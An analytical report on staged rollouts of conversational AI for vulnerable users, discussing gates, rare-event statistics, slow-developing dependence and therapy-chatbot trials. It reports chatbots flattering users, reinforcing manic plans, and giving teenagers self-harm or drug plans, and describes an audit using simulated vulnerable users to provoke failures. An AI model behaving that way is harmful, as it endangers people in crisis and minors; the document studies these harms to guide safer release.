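# Staged rollout designs for AI systems used by vulnerable populations

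## Staged rollouts, vulnerable users and conversational AI

A staged rollout releases a product in steps, with a check before each new step. Each step expands who can use the product or what it may do. Drug developers and software companies both release products this way, for much the same reason. A product can pass every test its maker thought of and still harm people the tests left out, and it is better to discover this with a thousand users than with a hundred million. This matters for conversational AI because children, people in crisis and people with mental illness already confide in chatbots, mostly ones not designed for them.

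Anyone planning a staged rollout has to decide who gets the product, for how long, what to measure, and what result stops the release. A company that wants its chatbot to remember past conversations might switch the feature on for one per cent of adult accounts for six weeks, count how often those users' conversations turn to self-harm compared with everyone else's, and switch it off if the difference exceeds a limit agreed in advance. Without the six-week wait, a harm that takes a month to develop may not show before the feature reaches everybody. If no limit has been agreed, managers will have to decide how much harm is too much after they have seen the numbers, perhaps with a launch date already public.

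A gate is a condition, fixed by the maker in advance, that must hold before a rollout moves to its next stage. A stopping rule, also written before the data arrive, specifies which results halt, restrict or reverse the release. The difference matters most when data are missing, for example because monitoring has failed. The stopping rule is then never triggered and the release continues, whereas a gate keeps the rollout at its current stage.

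Many releases are staged without a set length for each stage or a threshold for stopping. In January 2026 OpenAI began to roll out a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the company would track the rollout closely and use what it learned to improve accuracy. The European Union was to follow some weeks later because of regional requirements, not so that OpenAI could wait for results. The announcement gives no length for any stage and no error rate at which OpenAI would halt. The company may have had such thresholds internally, but outsiders cannot check them.

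### The chatbots and the people who confide in them

A general-purpose chatbot is a conversational AI sold for any use, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A purpose-built chatbot, as defined here, is one that its maker designed and offers for mental health support. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which evaluates digital health products, divides purpose-built chatbots into wellness chatbots, which coach people in coping skills, and clinical-grade chatbots, which deliver psychotherapy. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes companion chatbots as specifically designed for entertainment, relationships, emotional well-being or care of the elderly. A companion chatbot counts as purpose-built only if its maker offers it for mental health support, which makers do not always make clear.

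The distinction between purpose-built mental health chatbots and general-purpose ones concerns what the maker offers, and the underlying technology can differ little. Developers say that they train purpose-built chatbots on mental health data and therapeutic techniques, but both kinds run on large language models, can give wrong answers confidently, and lack a clinician's judgement. A small company's therapy product may also depend on a large company's model, which the large company can change on its own schedule.

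Nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 asked an AI chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* of November 2026 (GAO-27-109184). *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) gives the same proportion, 19.2 per cent. Its abstract, reproduced in the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026), estimates from 1,009 respondents that this amounts to about 8.2 million young people. Of those who sought advice, 42.8 per cent, or about 3.5 million, did so at least monthly. The share seeking advice has grown fast, from 13.1 per cent a year earlier, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026).

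In the same survey, 91.7 per cent of those who sought advice rated it somewhat or very helpful. These ratings are weak evidence of safety because chatbots tend to agree with people and flatter them, as GAO notes, and a person who is wrong about something important may well find agreement helpful. Most of the young people had also told nobody that they were asking a chatbot, so a parent or doctor who noticed a problem would have no reason to connect it with the product.

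Other surveys give much larger numbers. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) reports that three in four teenagers use AI for companionship, a category that includes emotional support. Yet a 2026 Pew survey, cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026), found that only 64 per cent of American teenagers, and about half of adults, use chatbots at all. The two surveys must be measuring different things, and the narrower question about mental health advice is safer to rely on. For adults, the nearest equivalent is in Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, which reports that 24 per cent of a representative sample of 2,000 had used language models for mental health purposes.

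People turn to chatbots for mental health support partly because they lack alternatives. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) points to loneliness, too few therapists and an insurance system that many therapists decline to join, while chatbots are cheap and always available. Most people who seek this support from a chatbot use a general-purpose model, according to PHTI, which also cites an OpenAI estimate that about 1.2 million users a week have conversations indicating suicidal thoughts.

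Teenagers' typical use of ChatGPT looks mild. OpenAI told reporters in October 2026 that they spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average, and that fewer than 2 per cent use it for more than three hours at a stretch (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). But the average doesn't show the people a rollout needs to watch. The Decoder, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that about 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so even one per cent of them would be about a million young people.

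### What a rollout can widen

A rollout can widen by adding more users, by including new kinds of users, or by giving the product more autonomy, meaning that it does more without a human professional checking. Engineers usually think of widening as adding more users, going from one per cent to five and then to everyone.

In November 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, gave its outside advisers an exercise in which a product's use expands in stages, without any mention of user numbers. FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) starts with an imaginary therapy chatbot that doctors prescribe to adults aged 22 and over with major depressive disorder. The maker then considers selling it without a prescription to people with the same diagnosis. A later version would diagnose and treat depression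 on its own in people who have symptoms but whom no clinician has assessed. It would then cover several conditions related to sadness, so a user might simply be someone who has been feeling sad and hasn't seen anyone about it. Finally, FDA asked its advisers whether their answers would change if the users were 21 or younger.

An adviser who was satisfied with the prescription product would have good reason to ask for new evidence at each of these points. The self-diagnosing version is particularly awkward because it removes the clinician and admits undiagnosed people in a single step. If harm followed, it would be hard to know which change to undo. This is a reason to make one such change at a time where the maker has the choice.

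PHTI describes four levels of autonomy, using treatment for high blood pressure as an example. At the first level, a device displays readings and a clinician decides what to do. At the second, the software recommends a change of dose, which the clinician must approve. At the third, the software instructs the patient directly under an approved algorithm, and clinicians intervene only when a reading crosses a safety threshold. At the fourth, which remains hypothetical for blood pressure, the software starts and adjusts prescriptions without a clinician. A mental health chatbot could progress through similar levels, from offering exercises between a therapist's appointments to providing therapy without a therapist.

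Participants at a PHTI workshop in November 2025 disagreed about which patients should come first, and they did not settle the question. Some favoured starting with lower-risk patients, who are likely to have fewer adverse events (harmful occurrences during use, whether or not the product caused them). Others answered that these patients also have the least to gain, and that priority should go to people with little access to care, however complicated their condition. Starting with lower-risk patients protects people in the early stages but produces little evidence about those most at risk, so the stage that admits them needs its own gate and cannot rely on the earlier results.

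Developers of a general-purpose chatbot may be unable to choose a cautious order for releasing it to users, because a random one per cent of accounts contains roughly the same mix of people as the whole. If The Decoder's figure is right, a release to one per cent of all ChatGPT accounts would reach about a million minors within the first week, and possibly on the first day.

### Who counts as vulnerable

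A user is vulnerable to a system if age, illness, crisis or dependence, whether lasting or temporary, makes the system more likely to harm them than to harm most people. A recovering gambler is vulnerable to a betting app but no more vulnerable than anyone else to a weather app. Vulnerability therefore depends on both the person and the product, and it can change when either does. Research ethics has come to take a similar view of trial participants, treating vulnerability as a situation that fixed or shifting circumstances can produce.

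A 14-year-old's vulnerability lasts for years and comes mainly from differences between teenagers and adults in risk perception, impulse control, peer influence and emotional regulation, which OpenAI itself cites. Ortutay (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*, describes an experiment in which researchers from a watchdog group posed as vulnerable teenagers. ChatGPT typically warned them against risky behaviour but then gave them detailed, personalised plans for drug use, very low-calorie diets or self-injury. An adult could have obtained the same text, but the 14-year-old counts as vulnerable under the definition because a 14-year-old is more likely to act on it. The same child can be at no special risk from a program for practising French verbs. A maker can therefore reduce a child's vulnerability by changing the product, which is what the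 restrictions in ChatGPT for Teens are supposed to do.

In adults with bipolar disorder, the diagnosis is lasting, but the heightened risk comes and goes with manic episodes. Mania is a state of abnormally high energy and mood, usually with little sleep and a great deal of misplaced confidence. The risk also depends on the product, and would be lower with a chatbot that reliably challenged the user. Someone who decides at three in the morning to put their savings into a new business would ordinarily find that their friends object or are asleep. A chatbot is available at that hour, and GAO warns that chatbots tend to reinforce a user's perspective instead of challenging it.

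The recently bereaved person with no diagnosis is the hardest of these cases. Grief is not an illness, and most people who ask a chatbot how to write a eulogy or close a bank account will presumably come to no harm. But someone who has lost their main companion might come to depend on a chatbot that is always available. Under the definition, bereaved people count as vulnerable if they are more likely than most people to be harmed by a particular chatbot. That depends on rates of harm, which the maker cannot know before release.

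A definition this wide covers nearly everyone at some point in their lives, since nearly everyone loses somebody, but it covers far fewer people at any given moment, which is what matters for a rollout. The more serious consequence is that a maker's initial list of vulnerable users can only be a hypothesis. The maker should protect the people on the list from the start, and look for harm among people who are not on it.

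### Screening before use

A clinical trial can act on such a list because investigators set criteria for who may take part, and staff assess each volunteer before the treatment begins. A trial of a therapy chatbot could exclude people with a history of mania, or admit them under closer supervision. Prescription does something similar after a product reaches the market, since a clinician sees the patient first. In both cases someone questions the person before they use the product, though people can conceal things from an investigator or a doctor.

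The maker of a general-purpose chatbot usually has only a user's email address and perhaps a date of birth. OpenAI also tries to estimate users' ages. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically places anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17, or whom its system estimates to be under 18, in the teenage version. The estimate draws on how long the account has existed and when and how the person uses it. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds that the system also considers the general topics they talk about. Most of these signals accumulate only after the person starts using the chatbot. OpenAI says that it applies the safer settings when it has too little information. This helps protect new users who are minors, but it also restricts some adults until they prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

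The company also says that the system "is not perfect". The Decoder reports that it misclassified minors as adults in roughly 12 per cent of cases. If that rate still holds and about 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, the system classifies about 12 million of them as adults. A feature released to one per cent of accounts classified as adult would then reach about 120,000 minors.

Age is easier to verify than temporary vulnerability because it changes on a known schedule and a passport can prove it. No document shows that a person is three days into a manic episode or was widowed last week. A maker could ask about mental health at sign-up, and makers of purpose-built chatbots are better placed to do so, but the answer can soon be out of date, and a person early in a manic episode may feel better than ever and so not report a problem. Asking everyone would also mean collecting sensitive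 health information from an enormous number of people who only want help with unrelated tasks. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot therefore mostly has to rely on signs of temporary vulnerability that appear during use.

### Four traditions of staged release

Phased clinical trials test a treatment on successive groups of volunteers, usually starting with small ones, and each phase must produce acceptable results before the next begins. Investigators choose who may enter, and in later phases they generally compare people who receive the treatment with people who do not.

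Pharmacovigilance is the detection and assessment of a drug's harms after it is on the market, when far more people take it than took part in its trials. Its practitioners collect reports of adverse events and search them for signals. A signal is evidence, strong enough to need investigation, that the drug may be causing a harm.

When medical device regulators assess mental health software, they start with its intended use, meaning what its maker says it is for, and then require evidence and controls in proportion to the risk. Many wellness apps fall outside device regulation, and the FDA has so far authorised no chatbot for mental health care.

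In a canary release, a software company gives a change to a small share of its users and compares them with the rest. If the comparison looks bad, engineers can roll back the change, which returns those users to the previous version.

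## Harms that only appear at scale

A gate can only stop a harm that the previous stage could have revealed, and some harms stay hidden in a small test however carefully the maker watches. The harm may be too rare to occur in a small group, or it may affect only people the test left out. It may take months to build up, or require a combination of features or a very long conversation that no tester tried. It may also appear only across a whole population, for instance when one update changes the chatbot for everyone on the same day. These problems need different remedies, since testing on more people helps find a rare harm but won't reveal one that takes a year to develop.

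### Rare events

Suppose a company gives a new version of its chatbot to 300 people for a month, and none of them has a psychiatric emergency. The true rate could still be above zero, as long as it is low enough that 300 people would quite often get through a month without an emergency. Statisticians set an upper limit by working out how high the rate could be before seeing no emergencies would be surprising, which by convention means it would happen less than 5 per cent of the time.

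Let p be the probability that any one person has an emergency during the test. If the cases are independent, the probability that all n people avoid one is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The upper bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. If an event occurs in none of n people, the 95 per cent upper bound on its rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

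| People tested without an event | Upper bound on the rate | What that rate would mean among 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 8 million people |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 800,000 people |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 80,000 people |

ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users in late 2025. The last column gives upper limits, and the true figures may be far lower, but a test on 30,000 people with no observed cases cannot rule out 80,000 cases among that many users. The limits also assume that the company would have noticed every event, and they cover only the length of the test.

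These harms are harder to detect because most of the events that matter also happen to people who never use a chatbot. If 15 people in 10,000 would have a crisis during the test anyway, and the new version raises this to 16.5, a company with 30,000 testers should expect about 50 crises instead of 45. Chance alone can easily move such a count by six or seven. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, the company would need about 1.1 million people on each version. A therapy trial could not be that large. But one per cent of ChatGPT's users would be about eight million people, so a large company could detect such a harm early in a rollout if it could count crises.

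OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15 per cent of active users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Another 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At those rates, a week's test on 300 randomly chosen users would have about a 36 per cent chance of including anyone with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and a 19 per cent chance of including anyone with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

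OpenAI calls this an initial analysis and warns that the estimates may change materially. The conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the figures substantially, and the company accepts some false positives to catch more real cases. The categories also overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. OpenAI does not appear to have published newer estimates, though its models have changed several times since.

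These figures count people in distress, not people harmed by ChatGPT. Someone who writes about suicide to a chatbot may have been suicidal for weeks, and the conversation may make things worse, help, or make no difference. Estimating harm requires a background rate, which is how many of the same people would have reached the same point without the chatbot, and OpenAI's percentages do not include one.

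### People missing from the test

The rule of three limits the rate only among people like those in the test, and does not cover anyone the company kept out.

Suppose one user in 200 has a history of mania, and a new version triggers an episode in one in ten of them. Across all users, that is one episode per 2,000 people. A test on 3,000 ordinary users would include about 15 people at risk, and there is roughly a one in five chance that none of them would have an episode. If the company instead recruited 300 people with a history of mania, it should expect about 30 episodes, and would presumably stop the trial long before reaching that number. The harm looks rare in the larger test because so few of the participants are at risk.

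A maker may not know how many vulnerable people a release will reach. Estimates of how many psychiatric patients use chatbots for mental health are "largely absent", according to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of people seeking psychotherapy at a German university hospital.

### Harms that build up over months

The most often cited trial on slow harms, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), lasted four weeks. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot by text, neutral voice or engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages, and the researchers measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic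 use. The revised paper reports no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions.

I would be a mistake to take this as showing that a month of chatbot use is harmless.

The trial compared different ways of using a chatbot. It had no group that went without one, so it could not measure the effect of chatbot use itself. It was also too small to find subtle effects. With about 327 people in each of the text and voice groups, a simple comparison has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores vary.

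Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) point out in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* that participants who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes. But participants chose how much to use it, so the heavy users may already have been struggling. The same review describes a study that surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression.

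There is better evidence that some effects need repeated use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make it more or less likely to befriend the user. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and came back a month later.

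In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people's sadness when conversations ended grew over the month, and it grew faster with the friendlier versions. Those versions also left people about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship, an effect the researchers did not find after a single conversation. A company that tested only one session would have preferred the friendlier chatbot and seen no evidence against it.

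Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a friendlier version of a chatbot instead of a colder one, one more person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They treat this pattern as a sign of dependency, though it is not a diagnosis, and the friendlier versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. At that rate, the pattern would appear in about 43,000 more people for every million who used a friendlier version. An effect this common can be detected without millions of users, and this study detected it with about 2,000 people and a comparison group over four weeks.

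Randomised trials of new users have not become much longer. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games among 183 people over three weeks and found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. Researchers can instead take AI away from long-term users. Zhao, Wang and colleagues did this with 625 ChatGPT users in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), blocking access to AI assistants for two weeks in one group and one day in the other.

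Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and the difference was 0.16 at a follow-up two weeks later. These effects are small, and the researchers found no significant change in emotional state during the two weeks. The reduction in loneliness was larger among people who had held their accounts for longer, but was unrelated to how much they used ChatGPT each day. An effect that accumulates would produce this pattern, although early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways. About 26 per cent of the one-day group and 14 per cent of the two-week group dropped out before the final survey, which could have distorted the comparison.

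Studies that follow people for longer than a month disagree. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that lonely Chinese students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, had larger decreases in loneliness over five months. A survey that questioned people every four months found that emotional isolation tended to precede social use of chatbots, which tended to precede more isolation. But PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* reports that the link between chatbot use and later isolation disappeared when the researchers used a broader measure of social connection.

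*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, for about a year. It found a very small link between heavier use and lower well-being, explained by less time spent with people in person. Only 439 of the 1,182 respondents answered the second survey, and those who stayed may differ from those who left. I can conclude only that slow harm is plausible and, on average, probably small.

  

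A system can seriously harm a few people even when its average effect is close to zero, and a study of several hundred volunteers would probably not include them.

### Long conversations and combinations of features

Testers usually try one feature at a time in short conversations, but users run several features together and have longer conversations. A memory feature and a warmer voice might each be harmless alone, but with both switched on, a chatbot could remember a user's belief that the neighbours are spying on them and bring it up sympathetically the next day. A product with ten optional features has 45 possible pairs and 120 groups of three, so a company cannot run a separate human trial on each.

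In the month-long British trial, friendlier versions produced one extra person with the dependency pattern for every 23 users, and so did emotional conversations compared with political ones. Together they produced one for every 11, about the sum of the two risks. Testing each feature separately would therefore have given fair warning of the combined risk, but it would miss a harm that appears only when features are combined.

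Testing that stops after five messages will also miss a failure that begins at the two-hundredth. Most studies of chatbot replies, as Diel and colleagues note, start a new conversation with no history. Real users have old conversations and personal settings, and replies can get worse after several exchanges. OpenAI has since built a set of difficult long conversations and estimates that its October 2025 models remained over 95 per cent reliable in them.

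### Effects on a whole population

Unlike a therapist's bad habit, which can harm only their own patients, a bad habit in a widely used model affects everyone who uses it. An update can introduce one everywhere within days, as happened in April 2025 when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Suppose an update leads one extra user in 10,000 to call a crisis line during its first week. A trial might measure that risk correctly, and the developer might judge it tolerable. Among 800 million users, it would mean 80,000 additional callers that week, and some people who had never used the chatbot would find the line busy.

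Chatbots may also change where people look for help. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found that after three weeks with a chatbot that readily affirmed their views, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that people come across this kind of support during routine use, without having to look for it, and that it gradually changes whom they turn to.

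When Zhao and colleagues asked people about their two weeks without AI, 7.7 per cent of the responses mentioned turning to other people for help or interaction that they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. A small trial can detect whether participants ask other people less often when they have AI, but it can't show what happens once their friends do the same, because those friends are still used to being asked. If most people stopped asking, even people who never used a chatbot might find it harder to get help, and comparing users with non-users would then understate the harm.

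### Harms that a small test could have found

Many of the harms described above begin with what a chatbot writes to a particular kind of user, and a developer can examine that without any users. So a harm discovered only after a hundred million people have a product may have been detectable before release.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) audited nine chatbots in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. A language model played users with one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment. Each simulated user also had one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to agree with a false belief or help with a risky plan. The researchers ran every pairing of vulnerability and aim three times with each chatbot, for a total of 810 conversations. A second model scored the replies from 1 to 10 for how concerning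 they were.

Simulated users with psychosis or mania received the most concerning replies. Replies became more concerning as conversations went on, even though no conversation lasted more than ten exchanges. Simulated healthy users with the same six aims received significantly less concerning replies, so a test on healthy volunteers would have missed much of the problem. Users with obsessive-compulsive disorder generally received safer replies, except when they sought dependence on the chatbot or help with a risky plan. The audit found these patterns without exposing any patients.

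OpenAI's results support the same objection. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, OpenAI scored its October 2025 model as 92 per cent compliant with the behaviour it wanted, against 27 per cent for the GPT-5 version released that August. OpenAI chose hard conversations, so the 27 per cent does not describe ordinary use. Still, about a thousand conversations were enough to expose a large difference, and the worse version was already in public use. OpenAI did not announce until October that it was adding emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future releases.

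Smaller developers can run such tests too. VERA-MH, an open-source test, uses simulated conversations to check how chatbots detect and respond to suicide risk. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compared VERA-MH's ratings with those of expert clinicians.

The objection has limits, because a concerning reply may not injure anyone. The 810 conversations used simulated users designed to provoke failures, so they do not show how often such replies occur in real life. Weilnhammer and colleagues also reached the models through developer interfaces, which lack some of the consumer products' safeguards. Even clinicians disagreed about what was concerning. Their ratings correlated at only 0.41 with one another and at 0.49 with the automated judge's.

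The research literature has the same gap between what chatbots write and what happens to people. Diel and colleagues screened 3,137 articles and included 119 in their review. They list 22 types of risk and harm, including false information, excessive agreement, emotional dependence and the sudden loss of a service, but they drew the list from 32 conceptual papers that they call speculative. Of 29 papers on mental health support, 18 tested chatbots on written cases or benchmarks, which cannot show how the replies affect readers. Of seven papers on "AI psychosis", six were conceptual. The evidence was strongest for the loss of cognitive performance when people hand their thinking to a chatbot, where three experiments point to a causal effect.

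The objection therefore holds for much of what chatbots do, but not for many of the consequences. A developer can learn before release that its model encourages a manic user's spending plans, but it cannot learn from simulated conversations how many users will then spend their savings.

### Telling a scale-only harm from a neglected one

A harm is scale-only if the maker could not reasonably and ethically have run any test, before the stage at which the harm appeared, that had a good chance of revealing the harm or the chatbot behaviour that caused it. If such a test existed and the maker did not run it, or ran it and ignored the result, the harm is neglected. A sensible threshold for "a good chance" is 80 per cent, the usual standard for planning a trial.

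A reviewer applying the test starts with the harm and works out the smallest study that would have found it, including which people or simulated users it would need, how many of them, which features it would cover and how long it would run. The reviewer then compares that study with what the maker could have done at the time. The maker should not be judged with hindsight. A company that released a chatbot in 2022 had less information than one releasing a chatbot now, which can check a published list of 22 harms.

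If an AI system encourages a manic user's plans, that is a neglected harm, because a few dozen simulated conversations would probably reveal it. A rise in crises from 15 to 16.5 per 10,000 people, with nothing visibly wrong in the replies, is a scale-only harm for a company with 30,000 testers, because that is too few people to detect the rise reliably. It is no longer scale-only once the company has a few million users and could compare people using the new version with people using the old one. If the company then releases the new version to everyone without making that comparison, the additional harm is neglected.

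Slow harms need the same treatment at each stage. A company is not neglecting a harm that takes a year to appear if it misses it at launch, because nobody can know then what a year of use will do. But if the company gives the feature to every user in the first month, it will have no users without the feature to compare them with at the end of the year, and it could have foreseen that at launch.

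## Phased clinical trials

Several teams have tested therapy chatbots in clinical trials, as developers do with new drugs. Some trials found benefits over a few weeks, but they provide little evidence about harms that are rare or slow to appear, and they mostly left out the people at greatest risk.

### Phases I to IV

FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research for patients, gives these typical figures for drugs:

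| Phase | Main question | People | Typical length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | How much can people tolerate, and what does the drug do in the body? | 20 to 100, healthy or with the condition | Several months | About 70 per cent |
| II | Does it seem to work for this condition, and what are the common short-term side effects? | Up to several hundred with the condition | Several months to two years | About 33 per cent |
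| III | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 300 to 3,000 with the condition | One to four years | 25 to 30 per cent |
| IV | What happens in wider use after approval? | Several thousand with the condition | Varies | Already on sale |

Before phase I, the developer sends the FDA the results of animal tests and a plan for the trial. The agency has 30 days to review them and can block the trial if volunteers would face unreasonable risk. Under US regulations (eCFR, *Phases of an investigation*), phase I should reveal enough about how the drug behaves in the body for researchers to design a sound phase II study. Phase III begins only once researchers have preliminary evidence that the drug works. The phases can overlap, but a developer still needs the earlier evidence to justify the later trial.

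Multiplying the shares in the table suggests that six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter phase I get through phase III. Developers abandon some of the others for commercial reasons. Even so, a drug company starting phase I should expect to stop before the end of phase III, whereas software companies usually expect a rollout to reach everybody.

The FDA generally asked for two large controlled trials before approving a drug. In February 2026, its commissioner, Marty Makary, and a senior colleague, Vinay Prasad, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would normally be enough. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports their argument that a second trial adds little if both have the same bad design. Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, objected that a two-page article did not explain how they had reached the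 decision. Makary and Prasad said the agency might still ask for more trials if a treatment works in a nonspecific way, or if a trial measures a short-term or unstable outcome. The policy concerns drugs, but a therapy chatbot would be a good candidate for a second trial on both grounds, since it can affect people in many ways and mood changes from week to week.

The most useful safety benchmark is ICH's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), a guideline that regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on. It covers drugs taken for more than six months to treat conditions that are not life-threatening. Under the guideline, about 1,500 people should take such a drug before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year. If none of those 100 has a serious adverse event, the rule of three implies that the true one-year rate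 is probably no higher than 3 per cent. ICH does not expect these numbers to reveal much about harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000.

The guideline calls for more evidence if the benefit is small, if harms may develop late, or if a drug could add to an already significant rate of illness or death. All of these could apply to a chatbot for people with depression. Dependence may take months to develop, and depressed people already have a raised risk of suicide. For such a product, 1,500 people is better treated as a minimum.

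### Randomisation and control groups

People tend to look for help with depression when they feel particularly bad, and many would feel better a month later without any treatment. Researchers who follow only chatbot users will credit the chatbot with that recovery. A control group shows how people fare without the chatbot. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in ways nobody measured, such as whether someone has a supportive partner. If participants chose their own group, the more hopeful ones might all choose the chatbot.

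Control groups are just as important for detecting harm. Suppose 5 in every 100 chatbot users have a crisis during a large trial. That would be alarming if the rate in the control group was 1 in 100, and reassuring if it was 6.

In a drug trial, the control group can take a placebo. A convincing placebo chatbot is harder to make, so researchers often put the control group on a waiting list and give them the product when the trial ends. These people know they are missing out, which may affect how they rate their mood, and they can use ChatGPT while they wait.

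### Trials of therapy chatbots

Therabot is a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that, among users, depression symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent, anxiety symptoms by 31 per cent and concerns related to eating disorders by 19 per cent.

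These percentages compare Therabot users' scores with their own scores before the trial, but the control group, who were on a waiting list, improved too. After eight weeks, depression scores on a 27-point questionnaire had fallen by 7.93 points among users and by 4.22 points in the control group. A little over half of the users' improvement would therefore probably have happened without Therabot. The remaining 3.7 points are still encouraging.

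Researchers supervised participants' conversations with Therabot, intervening 15 times over safety concerns and another 13 times to correct its responses. That is about one intervention for every four users. At the same rate, a million users would need about 260,000 interventions over a similar period. Some participants may have needed several, and the staff may have been more cautious than necessary, but the trial cannot show what would have happened if nobody had stepped in. The researchers warn, in Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), that such systems can become dangerous to people in crisis without a clinician's oversight.

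Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, came closer to having a placebo. For two weeks, 81 adults used a generative AI version of Woebot, an app that teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts, and 79 used a version that followed fixed rules. Sixty-six per cent of the generative group correctly identified their version, compared with 34 per cent of the other group. This suggests that about two-thirds of each group thought they had the generative version, so their expectations were probably similar.

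Nobody had a serious adverse event. The researchers, who all worked for Woebot's maker, also read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that gave a diagnosis or medical advice, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. They did find one in which the app told a hungover user that drinking can mean "having a good time and creating memories". By the rule of three, 2,207 replies without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 740, so a service that sent a million replies a day could have nearly 1,400 failures daily. The trial was too small for statistical tests, and it excluded people who had suicidal plans or had attempted suicide in the past year.

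The longest of these studies had no control group. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety who used Ash, a chatbot made by Slingshot AI. After ten weeks, depression had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.79, and both remained lower at 12 months. If the researchers used the standard deviation of the starting scores, depression fell by about 4.6 points, only slightly more than the improvement in Therabot's waiting-list group. Hull and colleagues point out that their participants improved more than control groups in other studies usually do, but those groups contained different people, recruited in different ways.

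The pilot's safety results may also be too favourable. The researchers counted only people who completed at least one follow-up assessment, so the results leave out anyone who quit immediately after a bad experience. At six weeks, 5 of 217 people had become more depressed, but that count excludes 82 of the 299 participants. The researchers found no significant sign that missing answers had distorted the results. Ash's automatic checks flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions as possible crises, and clinicians confirmed that Ash had directed the person to suitable help each time. The researchers found no missed crises in a random sample of 1,200 sessions, which is compatible with up to about 19 missed crises across the whole study.

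Following people for a year also doesn't test a year of use if most of them stop early. In the second half of the year, only 106 participants used Ash at all, and the median participant sent no messages. ICH's minimum of 100 people for a year refers to people who keep taking the drug at the intended dose. Three of the pilot's five authors are current or former employees of Slingshot AI, another holds shares in the company, and the fifth has received a research grant from it.

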